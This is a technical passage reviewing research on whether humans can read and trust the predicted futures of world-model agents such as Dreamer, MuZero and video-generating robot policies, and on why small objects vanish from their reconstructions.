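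The group found predictions that broke the rules of the game. In one, a damaged base regained health, which can't happen in this game. In another, the opponent had troops that it had no building to produce. After finding the first error, the group wrote a script to search for others like it, and found the same kind of error shortly before the end of four of six lost games. Once a person had noticed this kind of mistake, a program could check every later plan for it before the agent acted.

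However, these were experts looking at games the agent had lost, and they concentrated on moments just before its estimated chance of winning fell sharply. Nobody can choose moments that way before the outcome is known. *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) reports a controlled experiment on the same game with people who knew this type of game. Everyone had the replay and a full explanation of the agent's reasoning. One group also followed a structured review, adapted from the US Army, of what should have happened at each decision, what did happen and why. On average, people in that group were almost six times as likely as the others to find any particular error. So people found many more errors when they had a routine for reading the tree than when they only had access to it.

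Both studies used replays, so they don't show whether people would have stopped a bad plan in time. In the robot systems that screen plans before acting, a language model makes the decision, although Wu and colleagues mention earlier work in which people made it.

Bad plans are rare, which makes the reviewer's job harder. Suppose one plan in 100 is bad, and a reviewer stops 90 per cent of the bad plans but also 10 per cent of the good ones. Only about one stop in twelve would be justified, and a reviewer who is usually wrong to intervene may well give up intervening. Singh's participants also needed about three and a half minutes per failure, which is acceptable before a robot gives someone medicine but not before each movement of its arm.

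A direct test would show people the agent's plans, with explanations, before the agent carries them out. Few of the plans would be bad, and some of the explanations would be false. The test would measure how many bad plans people let through, how many good ones they stopped, and how often they believed a false explanation.

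## Does the agent act on the future it shows?

An agent's predicted future can match its behaviour without causing it. Such a prediction can still warn an observer about a coming mistake, but it doesn't explain why the agent acts as it does, and editing it won't prevent the mistake. Before treating a decoded future as a plan, an observer needs to know that the agent uses it to choose its actions.

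### Dreamer acts without looking ahead

Dreamer's actor learns from imagined rollouts, but when the agent acts, it uses the world model only to encode the observation (Svidchenko and Shpilman, 2021, *Maximum Entropy Model-based Reinforcement Learning*). Removing the dynamics predictor, the decoder, the reward and continuation heads, and the critic from a trained agent would not change its behavior.

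A decoded rollout can still be a good forecast of the agent's behaviour, because the same actor chooses the actions in both. The rollout's first action and the real one come from the same latent state, so they can differ only through random sampling. After that, the actor receives posterior states, which include information from new images, when it controls the agent, but prior states in the rollout. If the model predicts an open door and the door turns out to be locked, the behaviour diverges from the forecast.

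Suppose an observer decodes a rollout in which a robot passes through a doorway that actually contains a glass door. Retraining only the dynamics predictor could make it predict the collision, but the robot would still walk into the glass until the actor was trained on the corrected predictions.

### Agents that choose through their predictions

An agent that searches before each action uses its predictions to choose that action. PlaNet, Dreamer's predecessor, has no actor, so at each step it samples many action sequences, predicts the reward for each with its world model, and samples again near the best ones. After several rounds it carries out the first action of the resulting sequence. MuZero picks its action from the visit counts in its tree, so a change in a predicted reward or value can change the move. Hamrick and colleagues found that shallow trees did about as well as more complex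 searches except in the hardest reasoning tasks, so the deeper parts of the tree may matter little.

PlaNet and MuZero compare predicted numbers rather than pictures. DREAMSTEER, the robot system that compares 13 candidate futures, is unusual because its value model scores the decoded images, so an observer who looks at those images sees what the choice depends on.

An agent that can call a world model as a tool may not use its predictions, even when they are good. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, let nine vision-language models, all from 2025 or earlier, try out actions in a simulator before taking them. In the games and robot tasks, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so bad predictions can't explain the results. Average success fell for six models, rose slightly for two and stayed the same for one.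 GPT-5 used the simulator in only 21 per cent of these tasks. Llama 4 Maverick used it in nearly all of them, and its success rate fell by 8 percentage points. Results got even worse when the team required every model to simulate first. The models often discounted what the simulator showed and became more confident in a wrong first guess. A simulated future in an agent's log is therefore weak evidence that the agent acted on it.

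### Robots that generate video with their actions

The question is harder to answer for a *world action model*, a robot policy that learns to predict future video together with its actions. Most of these models are built from a large video generator. The video and actions start as random noise, which the network refines over several passes, called denoising steps, into a short clip and an *action chunk*, a sequence of commands that the robot carries out before predicting again.

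Whether the clip can influence the actions depends on which parts of its own working data the network may read. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Designing World Action Models*, compare six arrangements, which differ mainly in two links:

| Arrangement | Can the video affect the actions? | Can the actions affect the video? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate predictions | No | No |
| Video first, then actions | Yes | No |
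| Actions first, then video | No | Yes |
| Both together | Yes | Yes |

The second link, from actions to video, matters too, because without it the clip can't show what a particular set of actions would lead to. *ChangeWAM* (2026) tested a model with two action sequences from the same starting point, one with all the arm movements halved. With the link switched off, the predicted videos were bit-for-bit identical in all 160 comparisons, while with it on, the prediction changed every time. Without this link, the video shows what usually follows from the scene and the instruction, even if the robot is about to do something else.

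The best-known claim that a robot follows its predicted video comes from NVIDIA, in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026). Ye, Ge and colleagues built DreamZero, a 14-billion-parameter model that generates video and actions together. They attribute most of its failures to errors in the video, and write that "the policy faithfully executes whatever trajectory the video predicts". The robot's behavior closely matched the predicted video even when that behavior was unhelpful.

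A close match doesn't show that the video causes the actions. One network generates both from the same camera images, so if it mistakes a bag for a box, both will be wrong in the same way. Nor does the team's equation for the model settle the matter. With $v$ for the video, $a$ for the actions and $o$ for what the robot has observed, it amounts to

$$p(v, a \mid o) = p(v \mid o)\; p(a \mid o, v),$$

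which looks like a video prediction followed by a choice of actions to match it. But the rules of probability also allow

$$p(v, a \mid o) = p(a \mid o)\; p(v \mid o, a),$$

in which the actions come first. Both equations are true of any model that predicts the two together, whatever happens inside it.

DreamZero also discards its predicted video after each 1.6-second chunk and continues from real camera images. This stops errors from building up, but an observer has to save each clip before it disappears.

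### When the video is right and the robot still fails

In *GreenWAM*, Sidorov, Kornilov and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed comparison of predicted and real frames. They tested their model on RoboTwin 2.0, a set of 50 simulated tasks for two-armed robots. At every replanning step, they decoded the predicted frames and compared them with what the head camera recorded after the robot had carried out the chunk. They did this in familiar scenes, which matched the training demonstrations, and in changed scenes with new backgrounds, clutter, lighting and table heights.

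In familiar scenes the predictions were very accurate. In the successful runs, they beat a baseline that repeats the last camera image by a median of 9.6 decibels, which means their squared error was roughly a ninth as large. The team then reviewed 20 randomly chosen failures. In 19 of them, the predicted video matched what the robot went on to do, including how it failed, for example by never releasing a block, stacking blocks in the wrong order or dropping an object beside its target.

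Someone watching the video could in principle have seen these mistakes coming, but with little warning. The robot normally carries out 16 steps before it predicts again, so a wrong stacking order would show up only shortly before the robot placed the block. The review also covered only failures, so it doesn't show how often a viewer would have stopped a run that was going to succeed.

These failures also show how generating a future differs from planning with one. A planner that predicted a dropped block could reject that future and try another. GreenWAM generates a clip and a chunk of actions, then carries out the actions without scoring the predicted outcome, so correctly predicting a failure does not help prevent it.

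In changed scenes, 13 of the 20 reviewed failures came from misperceiving the scene. In some of these, the predicted video differed from what happened. In others, the video accurately predicted that the robot would grasp the wrong object for the task. With only 20 cases, the true share of misperception failures could be from about 41 to 85 per cent.

Sidorov and colleagues also grouped the runs by how closely the predicted frames matched the real ones. In changed scenes, success fell from 85 per cent in the most accurate group to 27 per cent in the least accurate, which contained a third of the runs. In familiar scenes, it stayed between 86 and 96 per cent for all but the least accurate 6 per cent of runs. Runs with accurate predictions in the first 100 steps were twice as likely to succeed later, which suggests that the link does not arise only because failing puts the robot in strange situations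 that are hard to predict.

The correlation may still have a common cause. An unfamiliar background could make the network misread the scene, which would degrade the video and the actions separately. The correlation therefore doesn't show that a better video would have made the run succeed. A poor prediction is a useful warning either way, and the robot can detect it without human help by comparing each predicted frame with the next real one.

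Sidorov and colleagues conclude that DreamZero's pattern, in which failures come from the video, holds in unfamiliar scenes but not in familiar ones. The two reports are consistent, because Ye and colleagues tested DreamZero by default in places and on objects it had not seen in training.

Designers can add the missing step by generating several candidates and choosing among them. *How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?* (2026) reports that a probe of the predicted future could rank candidate actions. The correlations between its ranking and the real one were 0.31 and 0.37 for turning on a stove and 0.54 for a microwave, but the model's own value estimate made poor use of this information. Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Future Compatible?*, rank candidates by how well their predicted futures agree with one another. When a robot chooses this way, the predicted future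 helps cause the action, because a different prediction could lead to a different choice.

### Leaving the video out

If the predicted video drives the actions, a robot should do worse without it. Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-WAM*, tested this with a model that learns to predict video in training but generates none when it acts. Its actions can't read the future video even in training. They compared it with two versions that do generate video before or while choosing actions, and with one that never learned to predict video:

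| Version | RoboTwin success | LIBERO success |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM, no video when acting | 91.8% | 97.6% |
| Video and actions together | 90.6% | 98.5% |
| Video first, then actions | 91.3% | 98.0% |
| No video training | 83.8% | 93.5% |

LIBERO is a set of 40 simulated tasks for a single robot arm. On both benchmarks, training the network to predict video helped far more than having it generate video when it acts. In a real towel-folding task, the version without video training succeeded only 10 per cent of the time. Yuan and colleagues suggest that video prediction is useful mainly because it teaches the network to represent scenes better.

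Fast-WAM and the version that generates video and actions together have similar average success rates, but they differ widely on some tasks. In RoboTwin's clean scenes, Fast-WAM opened a microwave in 62 per cent of trials and the joint version in only 3 per cent, while the joint version did better at hanging up a mug, by 71 per cent to 58. So generating the video evidently changes how a robot behaves on some tasks.

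For an observer, Fast-WAM resembles Dreamer. Someone could run its video network separately and watch the result, but the actions can't depend on that video because the design doesn't use it as an input when choosing them.

These tests used familiar conditions. Even RoboTwin's randomised scenes were familiar to Fast-WAM, which had trained on 25,000 demonstrations in such scenes. Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*, repeated the comparison under harder conditions. They used the same network and training for both versions, and changed only whether the actions could read the future video:

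| Test | Actions can read the video | Actions can't |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar conditions | 97.75% | 96.85% |
| Altered scenes, cameras or instructions | 67.7% | 53.8% |
| Only 10 demonstrations per task | 97.0% | 88.5% |
| New tasks, no examples | 6.3% | 2.1% |
| New tasks, video examples without actions | 69.9% | 5.9% |

The two versions perform about equally well in familiar conditions but very differently elsewhere. Tang and colleagues found the same pattern in separate experiments, where giving the actions access to the video raised success by about 15 to 16 percentage points under altered conditions and lowered it by 2 to 4 points in familiar ones. *Making Future-Predictive Representations Actionable* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists a smaller gap for the altered conditions, 59.1 against 51.5 per cent, so the size of the benefit is less certain than its direction.

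### Pure noise works almost as well

A further experiment by Zhou and colleagues makes it unlikely that the robot uses its predicted video to choose actions in unfamiliar conditions. They took the version whose actions can read the video and, without retraining it, stopped refining the video early. The network normally makes ten passes over the video. With only one, the future part is still pure noise when the network reads it, so there is no predicted clip to use.

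On one group of LIBERO tasks, a single pass was enough to beat the version without access to the video by 8 to 90 percentage points, depending on the test. The other nine passes, which turn the noise into clear frames, added at most 1.8 points and lowered the score in one test.

Pure noise contains no information about the future, so the benefit must come from what the network computes while processing it. The training objective suggests what that might be. The network sees a mixture of the real future video $y$ and random noise $\varepsilon$,

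$$y^{\tau} = (1-\tau)\,y + \tau\,\varepsilon,$$

and learns to output $\varepsilon - y$. When $\tau = 1$, the input is all noise. The output with the lowest expected squared error is then

$$u = \varepsilon - \mathbb{E}[y \mid o],$$

so subtracting the output from the noise gives $\mathbb{E}[y \mid o]$, the average of all the futures that could follow from what the robot has observed. On its first pass, in other words, a well-trained network already has to compute a rough forecast. An observer could decode it, and it would probably be closer to what the actions depend on than the finished clip is. It would also be hard to read, because it blends different futures into one picture. And since the actions read the network's internal activations, not this output, even the average is only an approximation.

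Zhou and colleagues then built Simple-WAM, which is trained to make a single pass over noise. Under altered conditions, it succeeded 79.5 per cent of the time, against 67.7 per cent for the version that generates a full clip. They suggest that an unfamiliar scene corrupts the generated clip, whereas noise has no content to corrupt. The noise still matters, because replacing it with zeros cut success under altered conditions on one group of tasks from 87.5 to 65.3 per cent, probably because the video network had never learned to start from zeros.

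The clean frames that a person reads may therefore not drive the action. They may also become rarer, because models run faster when they don't finish the video. Simple-WAM takes 75 milliseconds per chunk, while the full version takes 287. DreamZero has a faster variant that chooses its actions while the video is still mostly noise. On a table-clearing task, this variant made 74 per cent progress using one pass, while the ordinary version made 83 per cent using four. To watch either fast model's video, an observer would have to finish generating it separately, and the clip would show details that didn't exist when the robot chose its actions.

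### Changing the predicted future

The clean video could still influence the robot's actions despite the equal success rates, because two robots can succeed equally often by doing different things. A more direct test is to alter the predicted future inside a working policy and see whether the actions change.

Tang and colleagues did this with two policies that can use the generated video when choosing actions. They altered only the predicted future, keeping everything else fixed, including the current camera image. In one test they mixed up to 50 per cent noise into the predicted frames, and in the other they swapped the two future segments so that the later one came first.

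| Strongest change | Effect on actions | Effect on success |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, familiar or altered conditions | Under 1% | Little or none |
| Reversed order, familiar conditions | 2.3–2.4% | Down 6 to 11 points |
| Reversed order, altered conditions | 12.8–14.4% | Down 24 to 32 points |

So the predicted future influences these policies, and much more in unfamiliar conditions. Tang and colleagues conclude that the policies rely on the order of events in the video, not its exact content.

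The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. These networks are trained on noisy video, so we would expect them to ignore some noise. The result doesn't show what would happen if the predicted video clearly showed the robot picking up a different cup. The reversed video is unlike anything in the training data, so it may disrupt the actions whether or not the policy normally relies on the order of events.

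Wang, Zhang and colleagues ran a related test on Fast-WAM. The model generates no video when it acts, but a probe could still read information about what will happen next from its representation of the current scene. When they removed the part of this information that the robot's own position and actions didn't already explain, the model's actions changed less than they do when it starts from different random noise. So the network had learned something about the future that barely affected its actions. The team then built RelayWAM, which adds a small module to pass this information to the actions. Removing the same information from RelayWAM changed its actions markedly. Under altered conditions, RelayWAM succeeded 72.0 per cent of the time, against 51.5 per cent for Fast-WAM.

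Some robots leave no doubt about the link, because a formula turns the predicted video into movement. In Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Wrist-Camera Video Diffusion as Generalizable Robot Policies*, a network predicts what a camera on the robot's wrist will see, and a second network works out how the camera must move to see it. Because the camera is fixed to the gripper, the gripper's next position follows directly:

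$$E_i = E_0\, X\, P_i\, X^{-1}$$

Here $E_0$ is the gripper's current position and orientation, $P_i$ is the predicted camera movement, and $X$ is the fixed offset between the camera and the gripper. A different predicted movement gives a different action.

Even here, the second network reads the latent form of the video rather than the decoded frames. When Liu and colleagues gave a similar network the decoded frames instead, success at putting a vegetable on a slice of bread fell from 40 per cent to zero. In the example they show, the frames clearly show the gripper approaching the vegetable, but the network moved it forward without lowering it enough. With about ten trials per task, the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, frames that look like a good plan to a person can lead a network to make the wrong movement.

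### A test for a particular agent

For some agents, the design alone answers the question. A deployed Dreamer never computes the rollout, and Fast-WAM's actions have no access to the future video. Where a link exists, an observer can find out whether the agent uses it by changing the prediction:

1. Fix the observation and the instruction, and generate the action several times with different random noise. This shows how much the action varies anyway.
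2. Now fix the noise as well, and replace the predicted future with a different but plausible one, such as the robot reaching for the blue cup instead of the red one. The change has to be made in the latent states or activations that the action depends on, because editing the decoded picture would do nothing in most agents.
3. Make a random change of the same size for comparison.
4. Check whether the action changes in the direction that the new future implies, and by more than it did in steps 1 and 3.
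5. Repeat the test in unfamiliar situations, where the predicted future may have much more influence.

If the arm moves towards the blue cup, the predicted future helps to cause the action. If it keeps moving towards the red one, the original clip at best predicted the action without helping to cause it. If it moves somewhere else, the edit has probably disrupted the network, and the observer needs a more realistic replacement. An observer can run the equivalent test on MuZero by changing the predicted value of one branch, running the search again and checking whether the program picks a different move.

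## How can a frame look right when a small object has been lost?

A Dreamer-type agent learns its latent states largely by reconstructing images, and its training loss sums the error over every pixel. A ball that is crucial to the game may cover only four of 4,096 pixels, so a world model can lose the ball and still reconstruct almost the whole image correctly. Okada and Taniguchi call this failure *object vanishing* in *Dreaming* (2020).

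### What it costs to store a ball

The loss weighs two costs against each other. One is the error in the reconstructed image. The other is the amount of information in the latent state that the dynamics predictor did not foresee, which the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures in nats. For a single frame,

$$\text{loss} = \tfrac12\sum_i (x_i-\hat x_i)^2 \;+\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p).$$

Here $x_i$ is one colour value of one pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\hat x_i$ is its reconstruction. The posterior distribution is $q$, the prior is $p$, and $\beta$ sets how heavily the loss penalises storing information. Okada and Taniguchi write the first Dreamer's loss with $\beta = 1$.

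Suppose that a white ball, two pixels wide and two high, can appear on a black background at any of about 3,600 positions in a 64 by 64 colour image, all equally likely. The ball covers four pixels with three colour values each. Leaving it out makes 12 values wrong by 1, which adds half of 12, or 6 nats, to the loss. Storing its position in the latent state removes that error but adds $\ln 3600 \approx 8.2$ nats, because the state must identify one of 3,600 positions. A model that minimised this loss perfectly would therefore leave the ball out.

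Storing a rough position doesn't help. Narrowing the ball's position to a 2 by 2 block takes 6.8 nats and still leaves about 2.6 nats of image error, for a total of 9.4.

A ball three pixels wide and three high covers 27 colour values, so leaving it out adds 13.5 nats to the loss. Storing its position takes only about 8.2 nats, so the model keeps the ball. Contrast matters as much as size because the loss squares the errors. At half contrast, omitting the same ball adds only 3.4 nats, so the model leaves it out.

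### Why nothing looks missing

If the latent state contains no information about the ball's position, the decoder minimizes its error by giving each pixel its average brightness. The ball covers a typical pixel in 4 cases out of 3,600, so that average is about a thousandth of full brightness. On a 0–255 scale this is 0.28, which rounds to 0, so the viewer sees a clean black background.

The loss also barely affects common measures of image quality. Twelve wrong values out of 12,288 give a mean squared error just below 0.001, or a peak signal-to-noise ratio of about 30 decibels, which is respectable for a compressed image.

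A visible blur appears only when the latent state holds partial information about the ball's position. If it narrows the position down to 20 neighbouring possibilities in a 5 by 4 block, the pixels in the middle get a fifth of full brightness, and the viewer sees a grey smudge. A smudge is therefore in one way a better sign than a clean background, which also appears when the position has been lost completely.

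### What changes the sum

DreamerV3 makes information much cheaper to store. At weights of 1 for the dynamics loss and 0.1 for the representation loss, the ball's position seems to cost 1.1 × 8.2, or about 9 nats. But only the representation loss pushes the encoder to drop the ball, so the effective price is about 0.82 nats, and most small objects are then worth keeping:

| Object | Cost of leaving it out | Worth storing at weight 1 (8.2 nats)? | Worth storing at weight 0.1 (0.82 nats)? |
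|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1, full contrast | 1.5 nats | No | Yes |
| 2 × 2, full contrast | 6.0 nats | No | Yes |
| 3 × 3, full contrast | 13.5 nats | Yes | Yes |
| 3 × 3, half contrast | 3.4 nats | No | Yes |
| 2 × 2, 30% contrast | 0.5 nats | No | No |

The free bits, which switch off both divergence losses below 1 nat, matter less. The threshold applies to the whole latent state, not to each object. If the ball were the only unpredictable thing in the scene, the penalty for encoding it would fall from 0.82 to 0.72 nats. If anything else already used up the free nat, the penalty would stay at 0.82.

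Hafner and colleagues chose these settings partly because of this problem. Earlier world models needed a high weight for 3D scenes full of irrelevant detail and a low one for games in which single pixels may matter. *MuDreamer* reports that with the representation weight at 0.2 instead of 0.05, the pictures sometimes showed the floor and the agent's shadow as flat patches of colour.

Predictable motion also favours storing the ball, because the divergence counts only what the predictor failed to predict. Storing a ball that rolls in a straight line adds 8.2 nats to the loss when the ball first appears and almost nothing afterwards, while leaving it out adds 6 nats in every frame. Even storing a ball that moves at random to one of nine neighbouring positions adds only $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ nats per frame.

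*Efficient World Models with Context-Aware Tokenization* (2024) describes Δ-IRIS, an agent that compresses only the unpredictable part of each frame into *tokens*, the discrete codes that its transformer reads. It uses the same number of tokens for every frame, so small objects are presumably most at risk of being lost in frames where many unpredictable things happen at once.

Predicting rewards only partly helps a model keep track of a small object. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 whenever the ball is in a cup, which is half the time. A model that can't tell whether the ball is in the cup loses at most $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$ nats per frame. Training on this reward helps the latent state record whether the ball is in the cup, but not where the ball is. Predicting the *value* should do more, because the value depends on where the ball is before it goes in. When the MuDreamer team trained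 their agent's latent states without predicting values or past actions, the agent's mean score over 20 tasks fell from 784.7 to 505.4.

### A weak signal early in training

In practice, small objects vanish even when they move predictably or don't move at all, though by these calculations they almost never should. They probably vanish because training has to find the good solution in small steps.

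Suppose that a partly trained network places the 2 by 2 ball correctly with probability $q$ and otherwise puts it somewhere else. A misplaced ball at full brightness makes the image wrong in two places, for a loss of 12 nats, compared with 6 for drawing no ball. The best brightness is $q$, which lowers the expected loss by $6q^2$ nats compared with drawing nothing. For a network that is right one time in ten, that is only 0.06 nats. Correcting an error of one hundredth of full brightness across the whole image would lower the loss by 0.61 nats, ten times as much, so the early training signal is mostly about the background.

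Predictable motion also reduces the information needed to encode the ball only after the dynamics predictor has learned that motion. At the start of training, the predictor can't predict anything, so encoding the ball takes the full 8.2 nats in every frame. If the encoder leaves the ball out at this stage, the predictor can't learn the ball's motion from the latent states, and the number of nats needed never falls.

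### From Dreamer to DreamerV3

Okada and Taniguchi studied five simulated tasks in which the first Dreamer's reconstructions lost small or thin objects. In Cup-catch the agent swings a ball on a string into a cup, in Reacher-hard a two-link arm reaches for a small target, and in Finger-turn-hard a jointed finger turns an object to a target. The other two tasks use robot arms. One arm moves its tip to a goal, and the other inserts a millimetre-sized connector into a socket.

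They built an agent, also called Dreaming, that has no decoder in its training. It learns by *contrastive learning*, in which the network has to pick out the image that belongs to a latent state from a batch of others. They also cropped the images at random, a form of *data augmentation*. The scores are averages after 500,000 steps (100,000 for Cup-catch), and they ran the version without cropping on only three tasks:

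| Task | Dreamer | Dreaming | Dreaming without cropping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup-catch | 698 | 925 | 866 |
| Reacher-hard | 8 | 868 | 11 |
| Finger-turn-hard | 264 | 752 | 114 |
| Arm reaching a goal | 652 | 845 | – |
| Inserting a connector | 169 | 629 | – |

Reacher is the clearest case. Dreamer scored 947 on the easy version, which has a larger target, and 8 on the hard version. The hard version also demands more precise movement, but that can't explain the drop, since Dreaming's score fell only from 905 to 868. The target stays still throughout an episode, so a model that perfectly minimised the loss would have stored it. Dreamer therefore seems to have failed to learn the target, rather than sensibly leaving it out.

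Okada and Taniguchi credit the removal of the decoder, but the last column shows that removing it was not enough on its own. Without cropping, Dreaming did about as badly as Dreamer on Reacher-hard and worse on Finger-turn-hard. The averages are also rough, because each covers four training runs whose results often differed widely.

Okada and Taniguchi's agent instead lost the checkered floor on Cheetah-run. The floor was missing from the images produced by a decoder they trained separately, and the agent scored 566 against Dreamer's 781. The camera follows the running robot, so only the floor shows how fast it is moving. They suggest that the robot's posture alone was enough to tell the images apart, so contrastive learning did little to make the network store the floor.

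Okada and Taniguchi (2022), in *Dreaming V2*, also found that objects vanished from the second Dreamer's reconstructions. Their new decoder-free agent outscored the second Dreamer on all five simulated robot-arm tasks. The gap was large for lifting a block (327 to 165) and opening a door (383 to 190), but small for reaching a goal (776 to 704). The new agent did worse at Finger-turn-hard (484 to 600) and at both flat locomotion tasks.

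The same experiments suggest that it matters how strongly training penalizes the model for encoding information. When Okada and Taniguchi gave the first Dreamer several improvements from the second, including separate weights for the two divergence losses, its score on Reacher-hard rose from 8 to 247. This is only a hint, because the other improvements may have contributed and scores varied enormously between runs.

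These agents are now history, and DreamerV3 copes much better with small objects on plain backgrounds. *MuDreamer* compares it with an agent that learns by predicting rewards, values and past actions instead of images, first on the usual plain backgrounds and then with videos of driving cars behind the robot:

| Task | DreamerV3, plain | MuDreamer, plain | DreamerV3, video | MuDreamer, video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
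| Cup Catch | 957.1 | 930.8 | 27.9 | 904.5 |
| Reacher Easy | 898.9 | 907.0 | 154.2 | 914.4 |
| Reacher Hard | 499.2 | 733.0 | 10.6 | 13.5 |
| Finger Turn Hard | 810.8 | 886.5 | 39.8 | 226.7 |
| Mean of 20 tasks | 739.6 | 784.7 | 83.6 | 517.0 |

With a video in the background, DreamerV3 caught the ball no more often than an agent acting at random, which scored 31.5. If each colour value in the moving background is typically off by 0.1, the image error is about 61 nats per frame, ten times the error from leaving out the ball. The latent state has limited capacity, and reducing the background error by a tenth lowers the total image error as much as drawing the whole ball.

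Large objects can also disappear under these conditions. In the published examples, DreamerV3 reconstructed details of the background but not the robot's body. Each score comes from only three training runs, and the video results for DreamerV3 come from the MuDreamer team's own version of it, but the gap between the agents' scores is far too large for either to explain. Dropping reconstruction didn't fully solve the problem, since neither agent learned Reacher Hard with a video background.

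### Shrinking the objects again

Standard tasks on plain backgrounds no longer reveal the problem clearly, so *R2-Dreamer* (Morihira, Nahar and colleagues, 2026) introduces DMC-Subtle, a benchmark with smaller objects. It shrinks the ball in Cup Catch to a twelfth of its usual size, the pole in a balancing task to a twentieth of its width, and the target in Reacher to a third of its size. The important objects then cover only a few pixels.

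Their agent is DreamerV3 with a different objective in place of the image error:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} = \sum_i (1 - C_{ii})^2 + \alpha \sum_{i \neq j} C_{ij}^2$$

$C_{ij}$ is the correlation, over a batch of images, between feature $i$ computed from the latent state and feature $j$ of the encoder's output for the same image. The first term is small when the latent state predicts every feature. The second is small when different features carry different information, which stops the network from repeating the same few facts in all of them. The program rescales every feature to the same spread, so a feature that tracks a tiny target counts as much as one that tracks the whole background, whereas the image error has no such protection for small objects.

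R2-Dreamer performed about as well as DreamerV3 on the standard tasks and substantially better on the five tasks with shrunken objects. It kept DreamerV3's weights for the divergence losses, so a smaller penalty on information can't explain the improvement. This supports the view that the image error gives too weak a signal about small objects, even when the penalty is as low as DreamerV3's.

Morihira and colleagues also covered parts of the image to see which ones affected the policy's choice. In the Reacher examples they show, R2-Dreamer's policy depended mainly on the area around the target, while the other agents' sensitivity was more spread out. This test is useful because it gives evidence about what the policy uses, which a reconstruction does not.

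Randomly shifting the images clearly hurt R2-Dreamer on the shrunken objects, although random cropping had rescued Dreaming on Reacher-hard in 2020. Both changes teach a network to ignore small differences in position. This may be harmless when a target is several pixels wide, but not when it is only two or three pixels wide and its exact position matters.

### When a few pixels change the score

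Some world models lose detail because each frame has to fit into a fixed number of tokens. Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret (2022), in *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models*, introduced IRIS, which turns each 64 by 64 frame into 16 tokens, an average of 256 pixels per token. They report that IRIS is weaker on games where small details matter, and that using more tokens improves performance but requires more computation.

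In *Diffusion for World Modeling*, Alonso, Jelley and colleagues (2024) trained an agent, DIAMOND, inside a diffusion model that generates the next frame directly as an image instead of using tokens. For a visual comparison, they trained the DIAMOND and IRIS world models on the same recordings of expert play. In IRIS's version of Asterix, an enemy became a reward in one frame, an enemy again in the next, and a reward again in the third. In its version of Road Runner, the small blue dots that earn points appeared inconsistently. DIAMOND's frames had neither fault.

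When the enemy becomes a reward, each frame still looks like a normal scene from the game, so an observer can spot the error only by comparing neighbouring frames. The error reverses what the agent should do, since the agent has to avoid enemies and collect rewards.

The scores after two hours of play fit this explanation:

| Game | IRIS | DIAMOND |
|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 854 | 3,699 |
| Breakout | 84 | 133 |
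| Road Runner | 9,615 | 20,673 |
| Battle Zone | 13,074 | 4,702 |
| Demon Attack | 2,034 | 288 |

Alonso and colleagues say that small details matter in the first three games. They argue that the world model is the likely cause of the difference in scores, because the two agents learn their policies in a similar way. The last two games show that better pictures don't guarantee a better score. IRIS's gains from extra tokens are clearer evidence of the effect of detail, because the rest of the agent stays the same.

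An observer can look directly at the policy's input in IRIS and DIAMOND, because their policies take images. IRIS's policy receives the *reconstructed* frame rather than the original, so a ball missing from that frame is also missing from the policy's input. Dreamer's decoded picture is only indirect evidence of what its policy receives.

### Repairs that keep a picture

The most direct fix is to weight errors on important pixels more heavily, but the designer has to know which pixels those are. In the example of the 2 by 2 ball, with the penalty for storing information at full weight, multiplying the error on the ball's pixels by 1.4 would raise the penalty for omitting it to 8.4 nats, just enough to make the ball worth storing.

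Kim, Lanier and colleagues (2024), in *Make the Pertinent Salient*, instead blank out the irrelevant parts of the image that the model has to reconstruct. Their Segmentation Dreamer still receives the full image, but it reconstructs only the parts that a mask marks as relevant, such as the robot and the object it handles. The mask is easy to get in a simulator. Outside one, a general image-segmentation model produces it, given one to ten labelled examples.

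With videos in the background, ordinary Dreamer failed on all six control tasks tested. A version given exact masks did about as well on most of them as Dreamer does without distractions. On robot-arm tasks, its advantage was largest where the objects were small, such as a button on a coffee machine. Masking removes competition from the background but doesn't increase the penalty for leaving out the ball, so a sufficiently small object could still vanish.

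When the segmentation model's mask missed part of a robot's body, the world model learned to leave that part out of its latent state too. Kim and colleagues reduced this problem by training a second network to predict the mask from the latent state, then ignoring the image error on pixels that only this network marked as relevant. Scores rose from 486 to 619 on Cheetah Run and from 557 to 730 on Walker Run. But this repair can still fail to protect small objects. On Reacher Easy, one labelled example was too few for the segmentation model to find them reliably.

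The designer can also be wrong about what matters. On Cheetah Run, even the exact mask covered the robot but not the ground, and the agent did worse than Dreamer did without distractions. Kim and colleagues suspect that the agent needed the ground to predict its contact with the robot's feet. They also exclude games such as Atari, where it is hard to specify the relevant parts in advance.

An observer of such an agent still gets a picture, but it is blank wherever the designer saw nothing important. If a child walks into a robot's workspace and the mask includes only the arm and the cup, the decoded frame will show an arm and a cup on an empty background, just as it would if no child were there.

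### Repairs that remove the picture

Training without reconstruction avoids choosing the pixels by hand, and Hauri and Zenke showed on Crafter that it no longer has to reduce performance. It is also faster. Morihira and colleagues trained their agent in 4.4 hours, compared with 7.0 hours for their own version of DreamerV3.

An observer of such an agent has to train a decoder whose gradients are blocked from reaching the agent, and this often works well. MuDreamer's decoder reconstructed ordinary scenes easily. When the scenes had video backgrounds, it drew the robot in front of a plain or blurred background, which fits what the agent needed.

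But a decoder of this kind usually learns from the same pixel error, so it gets the same weak signal about small objects. It may leave out a ball that the latent state contains, as probably happened with the missing ball in Breakout. An object's absence from the decoded frame is therefore poor evidence that the agent has lost it.

An observer can weight this decoder's loss towards the ball without risk to the agent. Multiplying the error on the ball's pixels by 10 would strengthen the signal tenfold. Even with the extra weight, if the latent state held no information about the ball, the decoder would draw only a haze at about 1 per cent of full brightness, not a false ball.

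### Sharp objects that the latent state doesn't contain

A generative decoder has the opposite fault, because it can fill a gap in the latent state with a sharp ball in a plausible place. The frame looks much better to a viewer than one with no ball, but its pixel error is higher, since a misplaced ball adds 12 nats and a missing ball adds 6.

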